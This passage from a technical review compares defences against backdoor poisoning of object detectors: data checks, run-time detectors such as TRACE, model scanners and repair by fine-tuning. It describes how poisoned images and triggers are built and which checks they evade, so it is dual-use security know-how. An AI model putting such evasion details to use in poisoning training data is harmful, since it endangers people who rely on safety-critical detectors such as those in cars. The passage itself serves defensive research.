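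The detection method was tested on three datasets in which every image appeared twice, once clean and once with a patch at a random position. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | COCO | Pascal VOC | Military and civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
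| PAD, which locates and removes patches | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.902 |
| PaDiM, which finds defects in industrial products | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.538 |

Three other industrial methods were no better than guessing on COCO. They are designed for images that all look nearly the same, like photos of one product on an assembly line, so they work poorly on varied, ordinary scenes.

AutoDetect's AUROC fell to around 0.5 when the patch was much smaller than the slice, because averaging over the slice dilutes the patch's error. Its performance also varied with the pattern. The patches were digital, so it is unclear how well the method would detect a photographed sticker. Liezenga and colleagues did not test whether removing the flagged images and retraining a detector prevents the backdoor.

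The even split between clean and poisoned images also makes the results look better than they would in practice. AutoDetect's accuracy on VOC was 95%. Suppose it catches 95% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If half of 10,000 images are poisoned, it flags 4,750 poisoned images and 250 clean ones. At the 5% poisoning rate that Cheng and colleagues used, it flags 475 of each. If only 16 images are poisoned, close to the rate in their generation attack, it flags about 15 poisoned images and 500 clean ones.

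AutoDetect needs only a small set of images known to be clean, such as the 99 it used for the vehicle dataset. Someone has to verify these images, and a mistake could let many poisoned images go undetected. Zeng and colleagues tested a different detection method that relies on 100 clean images. It caught 99.95% of poisoned samples, but only 3.11% when the reference set included a single poisoned image. They did not test AutoDetect, which came later and may be less sensitive to such mistakes.

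Since AutoDetect ignores annotations, it should find a given patch equally well whether or not the attacker has also falsified a box. Its developers tested it only on BadDet's dirty-label attack, but it would be worth trying against Cheng and colleagues' scattered triggers. It would be little use against Zhao and colleagues' label-only attack, because the images are genuine photos of people with umbrellas.

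### Checks on images that hide another image

*TransCAB*'s poisoned photos look ordinary at full size and show an unannotated person only after the training software shrinks them. *TransCAB* tested three existing checks on 34 of these photos and 34 benign ones. The first, a scaling check, shrinks a photo, enlarges it again and compares it with the original. The second, a filtering check, compares the photo with a smoothed copy. The third, steganalysis, looks for unusual peaks in the photo's frequency spectrum.

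| Check | Measure | Attack images missed | Benign images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | squared error, default threshold | 38.2% | 17.6% |
| Scaling | squared error, adjusted threshold | 44.1% | 0% |
| Scaling | structural similarity | 76.4% | 17.6% |
| Filtering | squared error | 100% | 0% |
| Filtering | structural similarity | 100% | 0% |
| Steganalysis | spectrum peaks | 29.4% | 55.9% |

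Steganalysis missed the fewest attack images, but it distinguished them poorly from benign ones, flagging 24 of the 34 attack images and 19 of the 34 benign images. The scaling check with the adjusted threshold seems more practical because it caught 19 attack images without a false alarm. All these rates are rough because there were so few images. For example, steganalysis missed 10 of the 34 attack images (29.4%), which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 17% to 46%.

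The scaling and filtering checks measure how much an image changes, and are designed for cases where the hidden picture differs greatly from the visible one. In *TransCAB* the two are nearly identical except for the added person, so most of the image stays the same. The high false-alarm rate of steganalysis may be partly due to the benign photos in the test, because the researchers had used editing software to remove a person from the source images.

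A more direct approach is to review the resized images that the detector receives, with their boxes drawn on. The hidden person would then be visible but have no box. The reviewer might still take the missing box for an honest mistake, but a person who appears only in the resized image is hard to explain as an accident.

Preprocessing can also destroy the hidden image even if nobody finds it. *TransCAB* recommends using an unusual input size or first shrinking each photo to a random intermediate size, and its experiments confirmed the second method. Switching between common input sizes is less safe because an attacker can prepare images for several of them.

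### Evidence from classification

Two studies of image classifiers suggest other methods that might find poisoned data, though neither tested them on object-detection data. Smutny (2025) trained a separate network for each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset to score how much an image looked like that digit. For most digits, the networks distinguished mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones. However, the network for 4 gave higher scores to images of 1 and 9 than to real 4s, so it would have missed 1s and 9s mislabelled as 4s.

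The networks caught all the altered images with correct labels when the changes were large enough, but not those with the smallest changes. They also kept flagging clean images, which is expected because Smutny set the threshold at the average score of clean images, and about half of them would normally score below it.

SAGE, from Han and colleagues, starts with a small set of images that experts have verified as clean or poisoned. It uses a network trained on other data to measure how similar each new image is to these examples, then classifies the image as clean or poisoned, giving the most weight to the most similar examples. On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of clean-label attacks without triggers, and discarded less than 2% of the training data. The first verified poisoned images are difficult to get because inspectors miss most clean-label poison.

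Han and colleagues also explain why a check can work against one kind of poisoning and fail against the other. Deep k-NN, an older method, compares an image's label with the labels of the images most similar to it in a network's internal representation. A picture labelled "bird" is suspect if the pictures most similar to it are labelled "truck". This works well when the attacker has changed only the images and all the labels are right, but it gives no advantage once the attacker has altered labels too. In a detector's training data, a trigger on an empty road has no label of its own to compare, so even the clean-label case would need a new design.

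Automated methods for selecting clean data can do worse than random selection. Zeng and colleagues used five to try to select clean CIFAR-10 images from poisoned data. Against the clean-label NARCISSUS attack, one method chose 100 images of the attacked class, and all 100 were poisoned, whereas random selection would have given 90 clean ones. Abbasi and colleagues are more positive about filtering, at least against many dirty-label and patch-style attacks.

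### Matching the defence to the attacker

The table compares what four defences could find under different attacks. Most entries are inferred from how the attacks work, because few of these combinations have been tested.

| Attack | Re-annotating full-size images | Comparing with signed originals | Reviewing resized images | Searching for repeated patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted box with a trigger | restores the box | shows both changes | shows the missing box | may find the trigger |
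| Deleted box, person under umbrella | restores the box | shows the changed annotation | shows the missing box | only if it covers relations between objects |
| Triggers scattered on empty ground | finds no error | shows the changed image | adds nothing | may find the trigger |
| Hidden person in *TransCAB* | finds no error | no help if the attacker supplied the original | shows a person without a box | may find the T-shirt after resizing |
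| Object placed beside a road | finds no error | no help | adds nothing | may find the object |

Independent re-annotation is the natural defence against a dishonest contractor. The new annotators should not see the original annotations, because people tend to confirm a class proposed to them. Penquitt and colleagues found that showing a proposed class for kitchen objects in COCO raised its average probability by 16.8 percentage points, but they found no such effect on KITTI.

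Re-annotation is slow. In the KITTI pedestrian study, drawing a box took 44 seconds with the fastest method, and the simplest check of its class took another 38. At that rate, re-annotating the roughly 830,000 objects in COCO's training set would take about 19,000 hours. Low-quality re-annotation may not help, since it has introduced more errors than it removed. Even the careful 2026 re-annotation missed 3.8% to 11.6% of visible objects, depending on the dataset. An honest second team would still restore most deleted boxes, because there is no reason for its omissions to coincide with the attacker's trigger.

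Signed originals are easier to check. A digital signature lets a user verify that a file has not changed since its owner signed it. A client who keeps signed copies of its photos can discover at once that a contractor has added triggers to them, whether or not the annotations are correct. The same check would expose an image host who replaced a photo after a dataset's builders recorded its signature. But a signature doesn't prove that the signer was honest or that the scene was normal, so it doesn't protect against a publisher who signs poisoned data, a volunteer who uploads it, or a person who leaves an object beside a road before the recording starts.

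The best remaining evidence against those attackers is repetition. Both of Cheng and colleagues' attacks depend on one pattern that recurs in many images. A search could cut images into small pieces, group similar pieces and check whether any group always occurs with a particular class, or always without a box. It would also find a lot of harmless repetition, such as company logos, road markings and watermarks, so a person would have to judge the results. For LiDAR data, the search would have to compare clusters of points. There appears to be no published test of such a search on poisoned detection data, although clean-label poisoning seems less able to avoid it than any other check.

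## How easily a poisoned detector can be found and repaired

Many users download or buy a finished detector and never see its training data. The only trace of the annotations they have is in the model's weights. One might therefore expect a defence that examines the detector's behaviour to catch a trigger that hides pedestrians, whether the attacker deleted boxes (dirty-label) or added triggers to images of empty roads (clean-label).

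Few studies have tested how easily a poisoned detector can be found and repaired. The main ones used dirty-label attacks or assumed that the attacker controlled the training, and none tested Cheng and colleagues' clean-label attacks.

### Why a good test score proves little

A buyer who tests a detector on ordinary street photos never activates its backdoor, so even a backdoor that works every time has no direct effect on the test score.

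Some attacks lower clean accuracy, but a buyer can notice the drop only if they know what the detector should have scored. A detector trained on a company's private recordings has no published score to compare against.

Testing the detector with the trigger would expose the backdoor, but the buyer doesn't know what the trigger looks like. They can wait for the attacker to use it and try to recognise its effects, search the model for a pattern that acts like a trigger, or retrain the model and hope that the backdoor disappears.

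### Checking predictions while the detector runs

Chan and colleagues published a run-time check, Detector Cleanse, together with their attacks. The user needs the detector's class probabilities and some clean pictures of objects, which can come from another dataset. The check blends 100 samples from these pictures, one at a time, into part of each box that the detector reports. It then measures how uncertain the detector is about the class, using the entropy

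$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. With three classes and natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.03.

Blending another object into a real pedestrian should make the detector less certain. If a trigger produced the "pedestrian" box, the detector should stay confident, because the trigger works regardless of what surrounds it. Unusually low entropy therefore suggests a generation or misclassification attack. Unusually high entropy suggests a disappearance attack, in which the trigger weakens the correct class and no other class replaces it. The check averages each box's entropy over the 100 blends and flags the image if any box's average falls outside the normal range.

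Chan and colleagues tested this check on Faster R-CNN with 500 clean and 500 triggered VOC images for each of their four dirty-label attacks. At the most lenient threshold, they report miss rates of 6.3% for generation, 7.5% for regional misclassification and 9.0% for disappearance, with false alarms at about 2.4%. But the two error rates and the accuracy add up to 100% for each attack, which suggests that the error rates are shares of all 1,000 images. If so, the check missed 13% to 18% of the triggered images and flagged nearly 5% of the clean ones. A car that processes 30 images a second would then get up to 90 false alarms a minute.

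Detector Cleanse has a more basic problem with disappearance. If the trigger hides a pedestrian completely, there is no box left to test.

In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to solve this with TRACE, which tests each incoming image in two ways. It needs only the detector's final output and publicly available images.

TRACE looks for false objects by faintly blending different backgrounds into the image and recording how much the confidence of each detection varies. Detectors rely partly on context, so their confidence in a real car changes with the background. Their confidence in a false person generated by a trigger stays almost the same. Confidence in real stop signs is also very stable, so TRACE compares suspicious objects with reference pictures of their class and ignores those that resemble them.

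To look for hidden objects, TRACE pastes a stop sign at many positions in the image. In a clean image the detector finds it almost anywhere. Near a disappearance trigger its confidence drops sharply, and once the sign covers the trigger, its confidence recovers and the hidden object may reappear. TRACE combines the two results in one score:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(V_{paste}) - \sigma(V_{background})$$

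Here $V_{paste}$ measures how much the results vary with the sign's position, $V_{background}$ is the smallest variance in confidence among the remaining objects, and $\sigma$ maps each value to the range from 0 to 1. A high score indicates a trigger.

The table gives the AUROC on COCO. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The averages cover seven attacks, including the four from BadDet and the disappearance attack from Luo and colleagues.

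| Method and attack | YOLOv5 | DETR | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, BadDet generation | 0.913 | 0.825 | 0.770 |
| TRACE, BadDet disappearance | 0.880 | 0.857 | 0.856 |
| TRACE, average | 0.900 | 0.824 | 0.849 |
| Detector Cleanse, average | 0.657 | 0.635 | 0.633 |

Detector Cleanse did much worse in Zhang and colleagues' test than in its original one. They say that it depends on knowing what kind of attack to expect, but they also used different datasets and were promoting a competing method, so the gap may overstate its weakness. TRACE had its lowest scores, between 0.750 and 0.817, on COCO against an attack triggered by ordinary objects appearing together, which involves no foreign pattern that could behave strangely.

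TRACE is also slow. Its recommended settings use 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasting, which implies about 80 extra runs of the detector for each image. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, say that running both procedures on every input takes a prohibitive amount of computation. TRACE might be acceptable for occasional checks of stored images, but it is unlikely to be practical in a moving car.

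Compressing each image before detection takes little computation, but in the BadDet+ experiments, Dunnett and colleagues found no level of JPEG compression that greatly weakened the backdoor without also seriously damaging normal accuracy.

### Scanning a model for a hidden trigger

A scanner examines the model before anyone uses it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Django*, assume full access to the model and ten clean samples of each class. Django looks for a small patch that makes the detector confuse one class with another, or with background. In its simplest form, this kind of search minimises

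$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[L(f(x'), c_t)\big] + \beta \lVert m \rVert_1, \qquad x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot p$$

where $p$ is the patch's pattern, $m$ is a mask that determines where and how strongly it covers the image, and $c_t$ is the suspected target class. The second term favours small patches. A large enough patch can fool almost any detector, so only an unusually small one is evidence of a backdoor.

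This approach comes from image classification and works poorly on detectors, which make thousands of predictions per image. In one poisoned model, 84 predicted boxes surrounded an object, and the real trigger changed only about 10 of them. If the search averages over all 84, the unaffected boxes lead it away from the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner for classifiers, reached only 58% accuracy when Shen and colleagues adapted it to detectors from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors.

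Django gives more weight to boxes that overlap the object well and are close to changing class, and less to boxes that have already changed. It also narrows down the class pairs first, because COCO's 80 classes allow 6,320 pairs of an original and a target class, not counting disappearance, and searching them all would take very long. Shen and colleagues tested 168 models from three detector designs, including SSD and Faster R-CNN, and report accuracy up to 38% higher than six existing scanners. The backdoors caused objects of a particular class to be misclassified or to disappear.

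ODSCAN, a 2024 scanner from an overlapping team, also reconstructs triggers. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, it narrows the search by assuming that a trigger acts locally and turns one specific class into another, and it models the trigger as a single-colour patch. The same paper tested ODSCAN on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models with backdoors that affect a whole scene. ODSCAN labelled every model clean, so it raised no false alarms but missed every backdoor, for an accuracy of 50%. These attacks violate ODSCAN's assumptions, so the result doesn't measure how well it detects the attacks it was built for. On a further set of VOC models that included three of BadDet's attacks, its average AUROC was 0.58.

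DistScan, a scanner proposed in an August 2026 paper, checks a detector for poisoning without looking for a trigger. It runs the detector on clean images and counts how often each class appears among the raw predictions, before the detector removes duplicates. It flags the model if these counts differ too much from the class frequencies in the training data. The user needs the raw predictions, a small set of clean images and the class frequencies, but not the model's weights.

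Across 12 combinations of attack, dataset and detector, DistScan averaged 97% accuracy and missed at most 17% of the backdoored models. The accuracy figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold for each method that gave the best accuracy on the same models. They also kept only models whose mAP on triggered images was below 5%, so weaker backdoors might be harder to find. On additional VOC models, which also included YOLOv8 and DETR, the average AUROC was 0.87.

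### What survives fine-tuning

Users often fine-tune a downloaded detector on their own data. Even if that data is clean, fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor, because clean images don't contain the trigger and so training never penalises the detector's response to it. The backdoor weakens only if the weights behind it change for other reasons.

Chan and colleagues trained detectors on poisoned COCO images and fine-tuned them on clean VOC images. The table shows attack success rates, measured on COCO before fine-tuning and on VOC afterwards.

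| Attack | Faster R-CNN, before | Faster R-CNN, after | YOLOv3, before | YOLOv3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 95.4% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| Disappearance | 80.0% | 63.0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| Regional misclassification | 62.8% | 18.1% | 59.4% | 17.6% |
| Global misclassification | 47.4% | 13.9% | 48.5% | 14.5% |

Chan and colleagues attribute the differences to what each backdoor requires the detector to recognise. To generate a person, the detector only has to still recognise the trigger. To misclassify an object, it must also recognise the kind of object that carried the trigger in the poisoned data, and the two datasets define some classes differently. VOC's "tv" class includes computer monitors and laptops, whereas COCO's contains only televisions. After fine-tuning, the detector misclassified 5% of the "tv" objects as people, compared with 38% of the cars.

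Cheng and colleagues took a detector that contained their clean-label backdoors and fine-tuned it on 21,000 clean images from VOC and COCO's validation set. The object generation attack still succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and the success rate of the object disappearance attack fell slightly but stayed above 90%.

These rates are higher than those for BadDet, but they don't show that clean-label backdoors last longer. Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuning data included images from the dataset used for poisoning, while Chan and colleagues fine-tuned on a different dataset. The two studies also counted different objects in their success rates, and Cheng and colleagues' disappearance attack was already more successful before fine-tuning.

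For generation, the target classes make the comparison even harder. If Cheng and colleagues used hair dryers here too, the fine-tuning data contained very few labeled examples of the attacked class. VOC has no hair-dryer class, and the validation set would contain only about eight images with a hair dryer if they were as common there as in COCO's training set. Chan and colleagues' target class was "person", which is common in VOC, and their backdoor still survived.

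In the BadDet+ study of January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues tested fine-tuning on much less data, 50 or 100 clean traffic-sign images (about 2% or 4% of the training set). They repeated each test ten times with different images. They also tried FT-SAM, a variant that looks for weights at which small changes do not raise the loss much. Even with 4% of the data, the BadDet+ attack hid more than 40% of the signs in most cases. The misclassification backdoors from both BadDet and BadDet+ remained a serious threat, except for BadDet's on FCOS after FT-SAM. BadDet's backdoor, planted through false annotations alone, generally survived better than BadDet+'s.

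So misclassification isn't always easy to remove, even though it fell steeply in Chan and colleagues' test. The traffic-sign detectors kept the same classes and received very little new data, which fits the explanation that the change of dataset caused much of that earlier fall.

### Repairing the detector on purpose

In May 2026, Dunnett and colleagues proposed a repair method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The user needs the full model and a small set of clean, annotated images. The method picks an object, such as the pedestrian in the street scene, and searches for a slight change to the pixels inside its box that makes the detector miss or misclassify it. A backdoored detector should be especially vulnerable to changes that imitate the trigger's effect. It is then trained to recognise the altered pedestrian correctly.

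The search doesn't assume whether the backdoor causes disappearance or misclassification. It pursues both and favours whichever is easier to achieve. During the repair, the method adds the following loss, averaged over the predictions matched to the altered object:

$$\log\left(1+e^{\tau - s_{true}}\right) + \log\left(1+e^{s_{other} - \tau}\right)$$

Here $s_{true}$ is the score for the correct class, $s_{other}$ is the highest score for any other class, and $\tau$ is the score needed for a detection. The first term raises $s_{true}$ and the second lowers $s_{other}$. Without this extra loss, thousands of predictions about other parts of the image would dilute the training signal from these scores.

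Dunnett and colleagues tested the method on FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO against misclassification attacks from BadDet and BadDet+ and disappearance attacks from BadDet+. They used about 5% of the clean training data, which was 500 images for VOC and 100 for traffic signs. The results are medians.

| Dataset | Attack success, best older method | Attack success, new method | Triggered objects correctly detected, new method |
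|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 94.5% | 16.3% | 67.6% |
| Traffic signs | 65.3% | 3.7% | 86.1% |

The older methods were ordinary fine-tuning, FT-SAM and pruning, which removes parts of the network that clean images rarely activate. The new method keeps less of the detector's accuracy on clean images than they do, with a difference of up to 10% of the original mAP. It is much better at removing misclassification attacks than disappearance attacks. On VOC, misclassification attacks still succeeded 12.6% of the time after repair, and disappearance attacks 37.9%. With a quarter of the clean data, the overall attack success rate on VOC rose to 26.9%, still far below the older methods' rate with the full amount.

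Zhang and Liang (2024), in *Towards Robust Object Detection*, proposed an earlier method that both finds and removes backdoors. It compares the outputs of Faster R-CNN's proposal network and classification network, on the assumption that a backdoor mostly affects one of them. Because it needs both networks, it doesn't work for single-stage detectors. In the DistScan tests, it averaged 75% accuracy on VOC.

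### Do the labels still matter?

The case for ignoring the distinction between dirty-label and clean-label attacks is strongest when both produce the same behaviour. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that many older defences work against a patch that the attacker reuses but are less effective against triggers that change from image to image. Chan and colleagues' attacks and Cheng and colleagues' attacks belong together by that criterion, since both reuse one visible pattern.

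The table shows the expected result of each defence against Cheng and colleagues' two attacks. These expectations are inferred from how the defences work, not from tests.

| Defence | Access needed | Clean-label disappearance | Clean-label generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector Cleanse | class probabilities, clean object samples | fails if no box remains | should work |
| TRACE | final detections, public images | should work | should work |
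| Django and ODSCAN | full model, clean samples | uncertain, since every class is affected | poor fit, since there is no original object |
| DistScan | raw predictions, clean images, class frequencies | uncertain | uncertain |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | full model, clean annotated images | should work | outside its scope |

Most of the problems in the table come from the attacker's goal. Django and ODSCAN search for a trigger that changes a particular class of object, so they are poorly suited to finding an attack that creates objects on empty ground, even if the attacker planted it with false boxes. Dunnett and colleagues likewise excluded all generation attacks from their repair method.

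TRACE's background test might be less reliable against Cheng and colleagues' attack than against BadDet's generation attack. During training, BadDet's generation trigger appears on all sorts of backgrounds, whereas Cheng and colleagues' trigger always appears on a real hair dryer, presumably often in a bathroom. The detector might therefore respond to their trigger less consistently in other scenes. The effect can't be very strong, though, because the trigger still usually worked on driving images.

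Dirty-label and clean-label attacks that make objects disappear may affect different parts of Faster R-CNN. Deleting a box from the labels mainly misleads the classifying network, whereas the clean-label triggers that Cheng and colleagues used also lowered the proposal network's objectness scores. Zhang and Liang's method relies on a disagreement between the two networks, so it could give different results for the two attacks.

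DistScan gives the clearest reason to doubt that labels stop mattering, because false annotations can change the class frequencies it examines. Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 objects, including 30,000 people. If an attacker relabels 30% of the other objects as people, the annotations will list 51,000 people. A detector trained on them may predict people too often even without a trigger. Consistent with this, *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* found that misclassification attacks raised the predicted frequency of the target class on clean images. A clean-label attack does not change the label counts, so it cannot cause a shift this way. The trigger might still distort predictions in another way, as the scene-wide attacks did without favouring any one class. Running DistScan on detectors trained with Cheng and colleagues' data would show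 whether it does.
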